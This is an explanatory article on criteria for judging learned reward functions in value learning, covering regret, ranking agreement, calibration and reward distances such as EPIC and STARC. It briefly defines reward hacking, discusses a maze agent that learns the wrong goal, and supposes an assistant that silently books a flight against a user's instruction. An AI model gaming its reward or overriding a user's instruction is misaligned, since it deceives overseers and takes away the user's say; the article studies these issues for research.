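# Regret, Ranking Agreement and Calibration as Success Criteria for Value Learning

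## What a learned reward is, and three ways to judge it

Value learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what people want from their choices or behaviour, so that nobody has to write the goal as a formula. Formulas fail even for ordinary tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define a good scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person.

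In value learning, people instead compare examples of behaviour or demonstrate the behaviour themselves. An algorithm uses these data to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores behaviour. Developers then train a system to score well on the reward model, or use the reward model to select among the system's outputs. Chatbots made the approach famous, beginning with InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

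Researchers judge a learned reward by three main criteria. Regret is the true value lost when a system acts on what it learned. Ranking agreement is how closely the learned reward's ordering of outcomes matches people's ordering. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a system assigns match how often it is right. A system can do well on one criterion and badly on another.

### The basic terms, on a drive to work

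Suppose a self-driving car takes someone to work. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step of the trip or to its outcome, such as a small positive number for each safe kilometre and a large negative number for a collision. A *trajectory* is one complete course of events, from the start of the trip to its end. Its *return* is the total reward along the way, possibly with later rewards discounted (weighted less than earlier ones). A *policy* is the car's rule for choosing actions, such as when to brake or overtake. The policy makes some trajectories more likely than others, but it does not determine which one occurs, because traffic and chance also affect the trip.

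*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example of such a case. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and crashing has −50. A policy π that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return, usually written J(π), of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. It therefore ranks above a policy that always stays parked, which has an expected return of 0.

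Most passengers would disagree, which suggests that −50 is too high a value for a crash. If the other two figures are right, anyone who would rather stay at home than take that ride must value a crash below −90. The *true reward* is the reward function that would capture what the people concerned want. Nobody can look it up outside games and simulations, but analysts assume it exists because otherwise they could not say how wrong a learned reward is.

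A chatbot is a simpler case because the user's prompt is the situation, the whole answer counts as one action, and the trajectory ends with the answer. The return is therefore a single score per answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many methods make this simplification and treat each prompt as independent of the others.

### From comparisons to scores

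Most reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written a good one. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers the second answer.

A choice like this contains no numbers. The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

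$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference between them. If A scores 1 higher than B, people should pick A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats the other. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) equates one unit of reward with about 174 Elo points.

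The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by a small component that outputs one number. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower.

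The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Christiano and colleagues handled this by rescaling the learned rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread. They also changed the formula to allow a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, and the original formula puts the chance of such a mistake near zero.

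Demonstrations are the other main source of data. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour, given an assumption about how close to optimal the expert is. It doesn't help much with tasks that people can judge but not demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's.

### From scores to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, the system acts, the reward model scores its behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times. With chatbots, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving far from the original model, because an unrestrained policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. This is called the KL penalty, after a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

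Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The system draws n answers to the same prompt, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) tried it as a simple, training-free alternative to reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques.

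Both methods optimize for a high score from the reward model, and both can optimize too hard. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the learned reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the whole pipeline of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning. For chatbots, it normally starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The modern version goes back to Christiano and colleagues, who worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per decision. Between half an hour and five hours of this was enough for most of the tasks, and the contractors saw less than 1% of what the system did.

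They judged success in two ways. Most of the tasks had a built-in score, which they hid from the learner. After training, they compared how much of that score the policy earned with how much a policy trained on the real score earned. They also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no built-in score, so they could only watch the videos and judge whether the movement looked like a backflip. Almost all applications people care about also lack a built-in score.

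### The three criteria

Directly comparing the learned numbers with the true ones does not work as a test of a learned reward, even where the true ones are known. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the numbers greatly without changing any decision, while two reward functions with only tiny values can be very close together and still favour opposite behaviour. Each of the three criteria avoids this problem by measuring something other than the raw numbers.

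**Regret** is about the behaviour that results.

$$\text{Regret}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$$

Here π is the policy the system ended up with, π\* is the best available policy (or some other policy chosen for comparison), and J is the expected return under the *true* reward. In the driving example, the best policy earns 10 and the policy that crashes one time in ten earns 4, so the crashing policy's regret is 6. Researchers usually divide regret by the range of possible values to make tasks comparable. Mistakes in the reward model that never change an action add nothing to regret. Regret does include faults outside the reward model. For example, it is high if reinforcement learning fails to find a good policy for a perfectly good reward.

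**Ranking agreement** is about the order of outcomes. Its simplest form is ranking accuracy, where r̂ is the learned reward:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which } \hat r(\text{better}) > \hat r(\text{worse})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

People currently evaluate reward models mostly by ranking agreement, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) observes. This takes little compute because nobody has to train a policy, and human labels can stand in for the true order. The margins between rewards do not affect the result. A reward model that gives safe driving 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −1 ranks every pair of trips correctly, and it would still do so if it gave crashing −1,000.

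**Calibration** is about the system's beliefs. Under the Bradley–Terry model a reward model attaches a probability to every comparison, and it is calibrated if, for every value p,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

Across all the comparisons where a calibrated model gives one answer a 73% chance of being preferred, people choose that answer 73% of the time. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency over groups of similar predictions.

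Bai and colleagues ran this kind of check on the reward models behind an early Anthropic assistant. They plotted how often people had picked the higher-scoring answer against the size of the score gap, and compared the result with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the curve closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than their scores implied. The check mattered because the same scores then served as the reward for reinforcement learning. But it covered only a limited range of scores, and the researchers found significant failures once training pushed towards much higher ones.

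Good calibration and good ranking tend to go together, but not reliably. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares reward models from RewardBench 2, a benchmark on which a model has to find the best of four answers. The better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was loose enough that a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

### What each criterion takes for granted

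| Criterion | What it judges | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The behaviour that results | A true reward whose sizes mean something |
| Ranking agreement | The order of outcomes | A true order, with no sizes needed |
| Calibration | The system's beliefs | Observable frequencies to check the stated probabilities against |

Regret is the most demanding of the three criteria. Whether the car that crashes one time in ten is better than the parked car depends on whether a crash counts as −50 or −100, and we can't determine that value from any ranking of the three trips.

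Human data may or may not contain the missing sizes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what various kinds of data would reveal in unlimited supply. If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal only the order of the options. Everyone would always prefer the parked car to the crash, whether the crash is worth −5 or −5,000. If people err in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, their comparisons also reveal sizes, because the error rate shows how far apart two options are. These sizes are trustworthy only if people's errors have the assumed form, and the researchers think real data are unlikely to fit such assumptions perfectly.

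A true reward may also not exist at all. The usual justification for assuming one is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms, including that preferences never run in a circle, acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* argues that essentially none of these conditions hold for the preferences that RLHF collects. People's preferences drift while they are labelling, depend on how the question is framed, can run in circles when the options are complex, and have several dimensions that the method reduces to one. The objection applies to ranking agreement too, even though it ignores sizes, because preferences that run in a circle can't be ranked.

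Calibration can be checked by counting choices, which makes it look like the safest of the three criteria, but it doesn't test whether the raters chose well. Bai and colleagues found that their paid raters often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, and that the raters agreed with the company's own researchers only about 63% of the time. A reward model perfectly calibrated to those raters would correctly predict their preference for answers with dead links, and would train the chatbot to favor such answers.

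All three criteria presuppose a standard of correctness that has to come from elsewhere, and that standard is harder to name when people disagree with each other. The choice among the criteria depends partly on what can be measured and partly on what one thinks matters. Regret suits someone who cares about consequences and is willing to say how much worse one outcome is than another. Ranking agreement suits someone who wants the system to respect people's priorities without quantifying how much each one matters. Calibration suits someone who has to decide when to rely on the system's judgment and when to ask a human.

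## Measuring regret under the true reward

To apply the formula for regret, J(π\*) − J(π), an evaluator has to decide which policy to compare against, what scale to report the loss on, and how to combine situations where the system does well with situations where it does badly. These decisions can change which of two systems appears safer.

### Which policy to compare against

Most evaluators measure regret against the optimal policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of reward learning from weak to strong and puts this one at the weak end, because a learned reward passes as long as it identifies the best action. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a reward that passes but can later fail. An agent can reach states A, B and C, which the user prefers in that order. The learned reward also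 ranks A first but ranks C above B, so the agent goes to A and has zero regret. But if A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. If the true values are 10, 5 and 0, it loses the 5 points still available.

Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition that covers any pair of policies. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's expected returns under the true reward R₁ and the learned reward R₂. If J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), training on R₂ could move the system from π₁ to π₂, and the regret of that move is J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). These intermediate moves matter because real training rarely reaches an optimum, since developers stop early or restrain the policy with a KL penalty. Under this definition, a learned reward is good only if none of the moves it would encourage has high regret.

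### Raw or scaled

A regret of 6 is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the returns. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) reviewed how researchers in human-robot interaction evaluate learned rewards and found two versions of regret in use. Absolute regret is the best possible return minus the return achieved. Relative regret is one minus the ratio of the return achieved to the best possible return. The car that crashes on one trip in ten has a return of 4, compared with a best possible return of 10, so its absolute regret is 6 and its relative regret is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. But relative regret depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Adding 100 to every return changes no decision, yet it reduces the relative regret to 1 − 104/110, or about 0.05.

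Skalse and colleagues divide by the range from the best policy to the worst:

$$\text{Normalised regret}(\pi) = \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J(\pi')}$$

A car that always crashes earns −50, so the range is 60. The car that crashes one time in ten has a normalised regret of 0.1, and the car that stays parked has 10/60, or 0.17. Shifting or stretching the whole scale changes neither figure, but changing the value of a crash relative to the other outcomes can. If a crash is worth −5,000, the crashing car still has a normalised regret of 0.1, because it gets the worst possible outcome on a tenth of its trips, while the parked car's figure falls to 0.002.

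Normalised regret is therefore a fraction of what was at stake and does not show how much that was, so a film recommender and a self-driving car can both score 0.1 even though the car's mistakes can do much more harm.

### Average or worst case

Suppose system A behaves perfectly in 999 situations out of 1,000 and does the worst possible thing in the remaining one. System B loses 1% of the reward range in every situation. On average, A has a normalised regret of 0.001 and B has 0.01, so A looks ten times better. In the worst case, A has a regret of 1, while B still has 0.01.

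Training on an average has the same weakness. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to the corner does almost as well in training as one that learns to go to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in only a share α of the training mazes, and returns run from 0 to 1, the corner-seeking mouse loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse whenever α is no larger than ε. If most mazes after deployment have the cheese elsewhere, the same mouse fails in most of them.

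Their alternative objective is *minimax expected regret*:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Here Λ is a mix of situations and G is the expected regret on that mix. Worst-case regret is the regret that would result if an adversary saw the policy and then chose the situations in which it does worst. The mouse can see which maze it is in, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in any maze, and so at most ε on any mix of mazes it might meet in deployment.

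The experiments partly supported this. Mice trained in the ordinary way on randomly drawn mazes learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes separated the two goals, or about 1% in an easier variant where the decoy was a dish. Methods that kept replaying the mazes with the highest estimated regret all learned the right goal at 1% in the corner task. The most advanced of them, which could also edit mazes and received the exact best score for each, still learned the right goal in all three tasks at the smallest positive share the researchers tried, one maze in 100,000.

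Without the exact best scores, that method did worse than ordinary training in a harder task with keys and chests. It estimated regret from the highest return the mouse had achieved in a maze, but in the mazes that mattered the mouse almost never achieved a high return by chance, so the method underestimated regret there. Anyone measuring worst-case regret faces this problem, because the calculation requires the best attainable result in situations that nobody has much experience of.

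Worst-case regret also differs from worst-case reward. If the cheese in one maze is walled off, every policy scores zero there, so the worst-case reward is zero whatever the mouse has learned. Regret is the gap between the best attainable reward and the policy's reward. Both are zero in that maze, so every policy has zero regret there.

Average regret is probably a better measure than worst-case regret for harms that happen often and that people can recover from. It is close to useless for rare, irreversible harms, as the comparison of A and B shows. But worst-case regret is only as good as the list of situations it covers, which someone has to draw up.

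### The ethics built into regret

Regret has ethical commitments built in, even though it looks like a neutral accounting measure. It treats the sizes of outcomes as meaningful, counts only what the true reward counts (in most applications, outcomes), and lets a gain in one case make up for a loss in another.

Suppose a user asks a software assistant to book the nine o'clock train. The assistant has learned that she likes to arrive rested, so it books a flight instead without telling her. The train breaks down and the flight lands early. If the true reward covers only arrival time, cost and comfort, the assistant's regret is zero, because nothing else it could have done would have turned out better.

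Some of that is luck, which taking expectations removes. If the flight is 10 points better than the train on 40% of days and 10 points worse on the other 60%, always booking the flight has an expected regret of 2 points compared with following her instruction. But an assistant that overrides her only on days when the flight is better has no regret even in expectation, though many people would say it has still wronged her.

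A defender of regret can reply that people object to being overridden mainly because whoever overrides them is often mistaken, and that expected regret already includes the losses from those mistakes. The defender can also reply that the true reward can score actions as well as results, so it could include a penalty of, say, 3 points for ignoring an instruction, which regret would then count. This works up to a point, but an assistant that expects to gain 10 points by ignoring the instruction will still ignore it. Making the penalty infinite doesn't help, because every policy with any chance of an override would then be infinitely bad, and regret could no longer distinguish a careful assistant from a reckless one. The penalty also has to get into the reward somehow, and people who compare only finished trips provide no data on how much they minded being ignored.

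The disagreement is about whether being overridden is bad in itself and, if so, whether enough benefit can outweigh it. Someone who thinks it can may use regret with a suitably broad reward, but anyone who thinks no benefit can outweigh the loss of a person's say over their own affairs needs a separate constraint, such as a rule about when the system must ask.

Because gains offset losses in an average, a chatbot that gives a thousand people recipes 0.1 points better than before, and gives one person medical advice 100 points worse, has the same average reward as before. Even if that is acceptable, the sum may be meaningless. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out, nothing guarantees that rewards under different prompts share a common scale. Suppose the scores for answers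 to a medical question span 2 points and those for a poem span 20. A 1-point loss is half the range for the medical question but a twentieth of the range for the poem, yet both losses count equally in the average.

Adding a constant to every reward under one prompt does not change regret. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this shift leaves the best policy for that prompt unchanged, and the constant cancels because regret is a difference between rewards. Rescaling the rewards for one prompt does change its regret. An evaluator could divide each prompt's regret by its reward range, but this gives the gap between the best and worst poem the same weight as the gap between the best and worst medical advice.

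### Training a policy and scoring it

The direct way to estimate regret is to train a policy on the learned reward and then score its behaviour with the true reward, as Christiano and colleagues did with Atari games. This measures how the system behaves, which is what people ultimately care about, and no less demanding method has replaced it as the standard of comparison.

Measuring regret takes a lot of compute because every reward model needs its own training run. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) reports skipping this evaluation because training any policy in its environments took a lot of compute and finding an optimal one was intractable. It instead compares how the two rewards rank trajectories.

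A more basic problem is that the score doesn't separate faults in the reward from faults in the training. A good score can also mislead, because the reward may still be wrong about everything the policy never encountered, as with states B and C above.

Gleave and colleagues tested learned rewards in a maze where a simulated point has to get round a wall to a goal. They used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that trains a policy and a reward function together. The two resulting policies scored −5.4 and −5.1 under the true reward, about as good as the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. But when the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the two learned rewards, those policies scored −27 and −31. An evaluator who looked only at the original policies would have concluded that both rewards were nearly perfect. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied such "relearning" failures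 in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and criticized most earlier work for never checking for them.

Low regret on one task may not carry over to another. Wilde and Alonso-Mora simulated a robot that balances path length against jerky movement, for a user who cares equally about both (weights of 0.5 and 0.5). They compared two estimates equally far from the true weights, the first 0.4 and 0.6 and the second 0.6 and 0.4. In one task, the first estimate had a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. With the goal in a different place, the first had a regret of 0.17 and the second zero. They then drew weights at random for three robot problems and measured how well relative reward in one task predicted relative reward in another. The average rank correlation was 0.45 for navigating near people, 0.76 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. They also proved that in the worst case a good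 training score guarantees nothing about the test score.

Some approximations of regret need less computation. *FOUNDER* (2025), a paper on agents that learn inside a simulated model of their surroundings, uses Regret@k, which is the best true return in a fixed set of recorded trajectories minus the best true return among the k trajectories that the learned reward scores highest. This measure needs no training, but a learned reward that would lead a policy into disastrous situations outside the recorded trajectories can still have a Regret@k of zero.

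For language models, a formula can replace the training run. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the ideal policy for a reward r is the original model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^{r/λ}, then rescaled to sum to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) builds on this kind of result to derive how much true reward is lost by training perfectly on a stand-in reward. An evaluator can estimate this loss by drawing answers from the original model, scoring each one with both rewards, and reweighting them with the formula.

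For example, suppose the model gives a good answer (true reward 1) and a bad one (true reward 0) equally often, and λ is 1. Ideal training on the true reward raises the share of good answers to 73%. Ideal training on a reward with the two scores swapped lowers it to 27%, for a regret of 0.46. The calculation deliberately leaves out faults of training. It also becomes noisy when λ is small, because a few high-scoring answers then carry almost all the weight.

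### Differences that cannot matter

Another approach measures how far apart the two reward functions are, without comparing policies. The simplest way is to subtract one from the other everywhere, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. This has the same problem with raw numbers described earlier. Multiplying the trip values 10, 0 and −50 by ten changes no decision, yet the distance from the original is about 459. If the original values are instead divided by 1,000, the distance between the result and its negative is only about 0.1, even though the negative favours crashing on purpose.

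A useful distance has to strip out every difference that can't affect which policies a reward prefers, and measure only what remains. Scale is one such difference. Another is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a potential Φ to every situation and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

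$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the motorway has a potential of 5, everywhere else has 0, and there is no discounting. The car gains 5 points on joining the motorway and loses 5 on leaving it, so the two cancel over a whole trip. If leaving carried no penalty, the car could collect points forever by driving on and off. Shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting situation, so it can't change how any two policies compare. Engineers add shaping to speed up training, and learned rewards can also contain it by accident.

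Reward functions can also differ in a less familiar way when the same action can lead to several next situations. If overtaking ends in the left or the right lane with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 for the two results have the same expected value as a reward of 2 for each. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. They rely on a 2023 theorem that two reward functions order all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number.

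### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It puts both rewards into a standard form from which the shaping has gone:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for situations and actions drawn at random from distributions that the evaluator chooses. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new situation s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving the old situation s, and subtracts a discounted overall average. Shaping adds a bonus for arriving at s′ and subtracts the same bonus for leaving it, so the terms cancel.

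The evaluator then samples many transitions and computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance limits regret. The loss from following the optimal policy for the learned reward is at most

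$$\frac{16\,K}{1-\gamma}\,\lVert R\rVert_2\, D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ is the overall size of the true reward and K, which is at least 1, grows when the sampled transitions cover the relevant behaviour badly. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.95 and K = 1, a distance of only 0.01 still allows a loss of 3.2 times the size of the reward.

In the maze experiments, EPIC usually predicted which rewards would train good policies, even after the researchers moved the wall. They also built a reward called Mirage to defeat EPIC. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions sampled from random movement, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward, closer than an ordinary learned reward at 0.036. But a policy trained on Mirage scored −30, while one trained on the ordinary reward scored −5.5. Mixing expert behaviour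 into the random movement raised Mirage's distance to 0.40, because some of the sampled paths then reached the spot. No method that works from samples can detect errors in places the samples never reach, and training pushes a policy towards such places when the learned reward there is too high.

EPIC makes no use of how the environment responds to actions. That is an advantage if deployment may differ from training, but it also means that physically impossible transitions, such as a car jumping between cities, can influence the result. In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to deal with this. It follows the same steps but draws the random next situations from those that can actually follow:

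$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here S′ follows from s and S″ follows from s′. But the last term pairs S′ with an S″ that may be unreachable from it, so impossible transitions can still affect the distance. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three situations that follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones have a positive DARD distance, although every policy earns zero under both.

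### STARC and what it guarantees

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) is a family of distances that removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. The most practical version starts by picking any fixed policy π, for instance one that acts at random, and estimating the value V^π(s) that this policy would collect from each situation on. The standard form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

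This is how much better or worse it is to take action a now and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Averaging over the next situation S′ removes redistribution, and the two value terms remove shaping. The evaluator divides each result by its size, then takes the distance between the two rescaled rewards.

For a one-off choice among the three trips with a random π, the standard form is each value minus the average. The true values of 10, 0 and −50 become 23.3, 13.3 and −36.7, and dividing these by their Euclidean norm gives 0.51, 0.29 and −0.81. The earlier reward model that ranks every trip correctly, with values of 10, 0 and −1, becomes 0.81, −0.35 and −0.46 after the same steps. The distance between the two results is 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 2.

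The large distance is justified. The learned reward assigns zero both to staying parked and to a policy that drives safely on one trip in eleven and crashes on the other ten, since 10 × 1/11 − 1 × 10/11 = 0. Under the true reward, that policy earns −44.5, so switching to it from staying parked lowers the true reward by 74% of its full range.

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of any distance d between rewards. It is *sound* if a small distance guarantees low regret. In symbols, there must be a positive constant U such that for all R₁ and R₂, and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

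$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

It is *complete* if a large distance guarantees that high regret is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

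Completeness also requires a distance of zero between two rewards that are both indifferent among all policies. If a distance is sound, a small enough value guarantees low regret, and if it is complete, a large value means that high regret is possible. Every STARC distance is both sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the conclusion that significant improvements on STARC are unlikely. The theorems establish that U and L exist, but not that U is small. In the same environment, a STARC distance of 0.05 gives a smaller upper bound on regret than a distance of 0.5, but the distance alone doesn't determine the size of the regret.

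EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound in this sense. Its bound scales with the size of the reward, while the definition of soundness scales with the range of returns that policies can achieve, and the two can be very different. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two situations an action leads to, and both the true and the learned reward assign +1,000 to one and −1,000 to the other. No policy can influence the coin, so these values average to zero. Suppose also that the two rewards disagree completely about the single point that the agent does control. The shared values far outweigh the disagreement, so the correlation is close to 1 and the EPIC distance is close to 0. Yet the policy that is optimal under the learned reward is the worst one available under the true reward. STARC averages over the coin toss first, which leaves only the disagreement.

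Some of this follows from EPIC's purpose, which is to compare rewards across unknown environments. It can't average over random outcomes whose probabilities it doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues also point out that no distance could be complete for all environments. In an environment where actions have no effect, regret is zero whatever the reward. STARC gets its stronger guarantees by being specific to one environment, so an evaluator who expects conditions to change has to recompute it for the new ones.

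### How closely the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures of the distance between reward functions, each combining a standard form, a way of rescaling and a way of taking the distance. They generated 192 small random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and drew 49,152 pairs of reward functions. For each pair, they computed the regret of using either reward's optimal policy in place of the other's. They then checked how closely each measure correlated with this regret across the pairs.

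| Standard form | No rescaling | Rescaling and distance as in EPIC | Best combination tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| STARC | 0.146 | 0.856 | 0.873 |

The first two columns of figures use Euclidean distance, but STARC's best figure comes from summing absolute differences instead. The highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876, comes from a closely related measure that doesn't average over next states, so it isn't strictly a STARC distance.

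STARC is the most reliable choice here, but its margin depends on details that the theory doesn't specify. DARD with well-chosen settings (0.861) slightly beats STARC with EPIC's settings (0.856), and EPIC with badly chosen settings scores only 0.052. Rescaling matters most, since no standard form gets above 0.2 without it. Even a correlation of 0.873 leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. The test also favours these methods somewhat, because the researchers added random scaling and shaping to many of the rewards, and the methods are designed to remove those differences.

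The results were less accurate in Reacher, a larger environment and a standard simulation of a robot arm that has to touch a target. The arm moves continuously rather than between a short list of situations, so the researchers couldn't calculate the STARC distance exactly and estimated it from samples. A reward that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, lesser target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward, where the correct value is 2.

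The estimates rank the reward models correctly, so they could be used to choose among them. But the estimation adds up absolute differences, so all sampling noise increases the distance, and even a perfect reward ends up nearly halfway along the scale. A sound distance is useful mainly because a small value rules out high regret. In Reacher, however, none of the estimates were small, even for a reward that should have had a small distance.

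### When most transitions are missing

Most practical datasets cover even fewer transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but fewer than 400 are possible for an agent that moves one square at a time. EPIC's averages require coverage of nearly all the conceivable transitions.

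One test used eight situations in which every reward was 1 plus random shaping. A correct standard form removes the shaping and gives the same result every time. EPIC did so with complete data. With a third of the transitions missing, its results had a standard deviation of 2.84 over 1,000 runs. With 77% missing, the standard deviation was 7.36, several times the reward it was supposed to recover. DARD's results varied less because it uses nearby transitions, which the data are more likely to contain.

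They propose the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), which averages over consecutive states in the data and adds four more terms to cancel the shaping that remains. They prove that, if the data include nearly all of the natural next steps, the upper bound on SRRD's leftover shaping error is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

One experiment used sampled pairs of rewards that differed only in shaping, and SRRD came closest to the correct distance of zero. That result proves little on its own, since a measure that always returned zero would have done best. A further experiment addresses this by using the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward function, in settings from grid worlds to the video game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and more accurate than DARD in 24.

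Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their tests because it requires the value of a policy in every situation, and estimating those values takes repeated computation that can be about as heavy as the training these distances were meant to avoid. Skalse and colleagues consider this acceptable because the policy is fixed and can be as simple as acting at random, so nobody has to search for a good one. Who is right probably depends on the size of the environment. SRRD still needs to be tested against regret itself, because recognising which agent produced a reward is a different task from predicting how much true value a policy will lose.

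### The missing true reward

Every method so far requires a comparison with the true reward, which Gleave and colleagues concede is rarely possible outside benchmarks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora use simulated users for the same reason.

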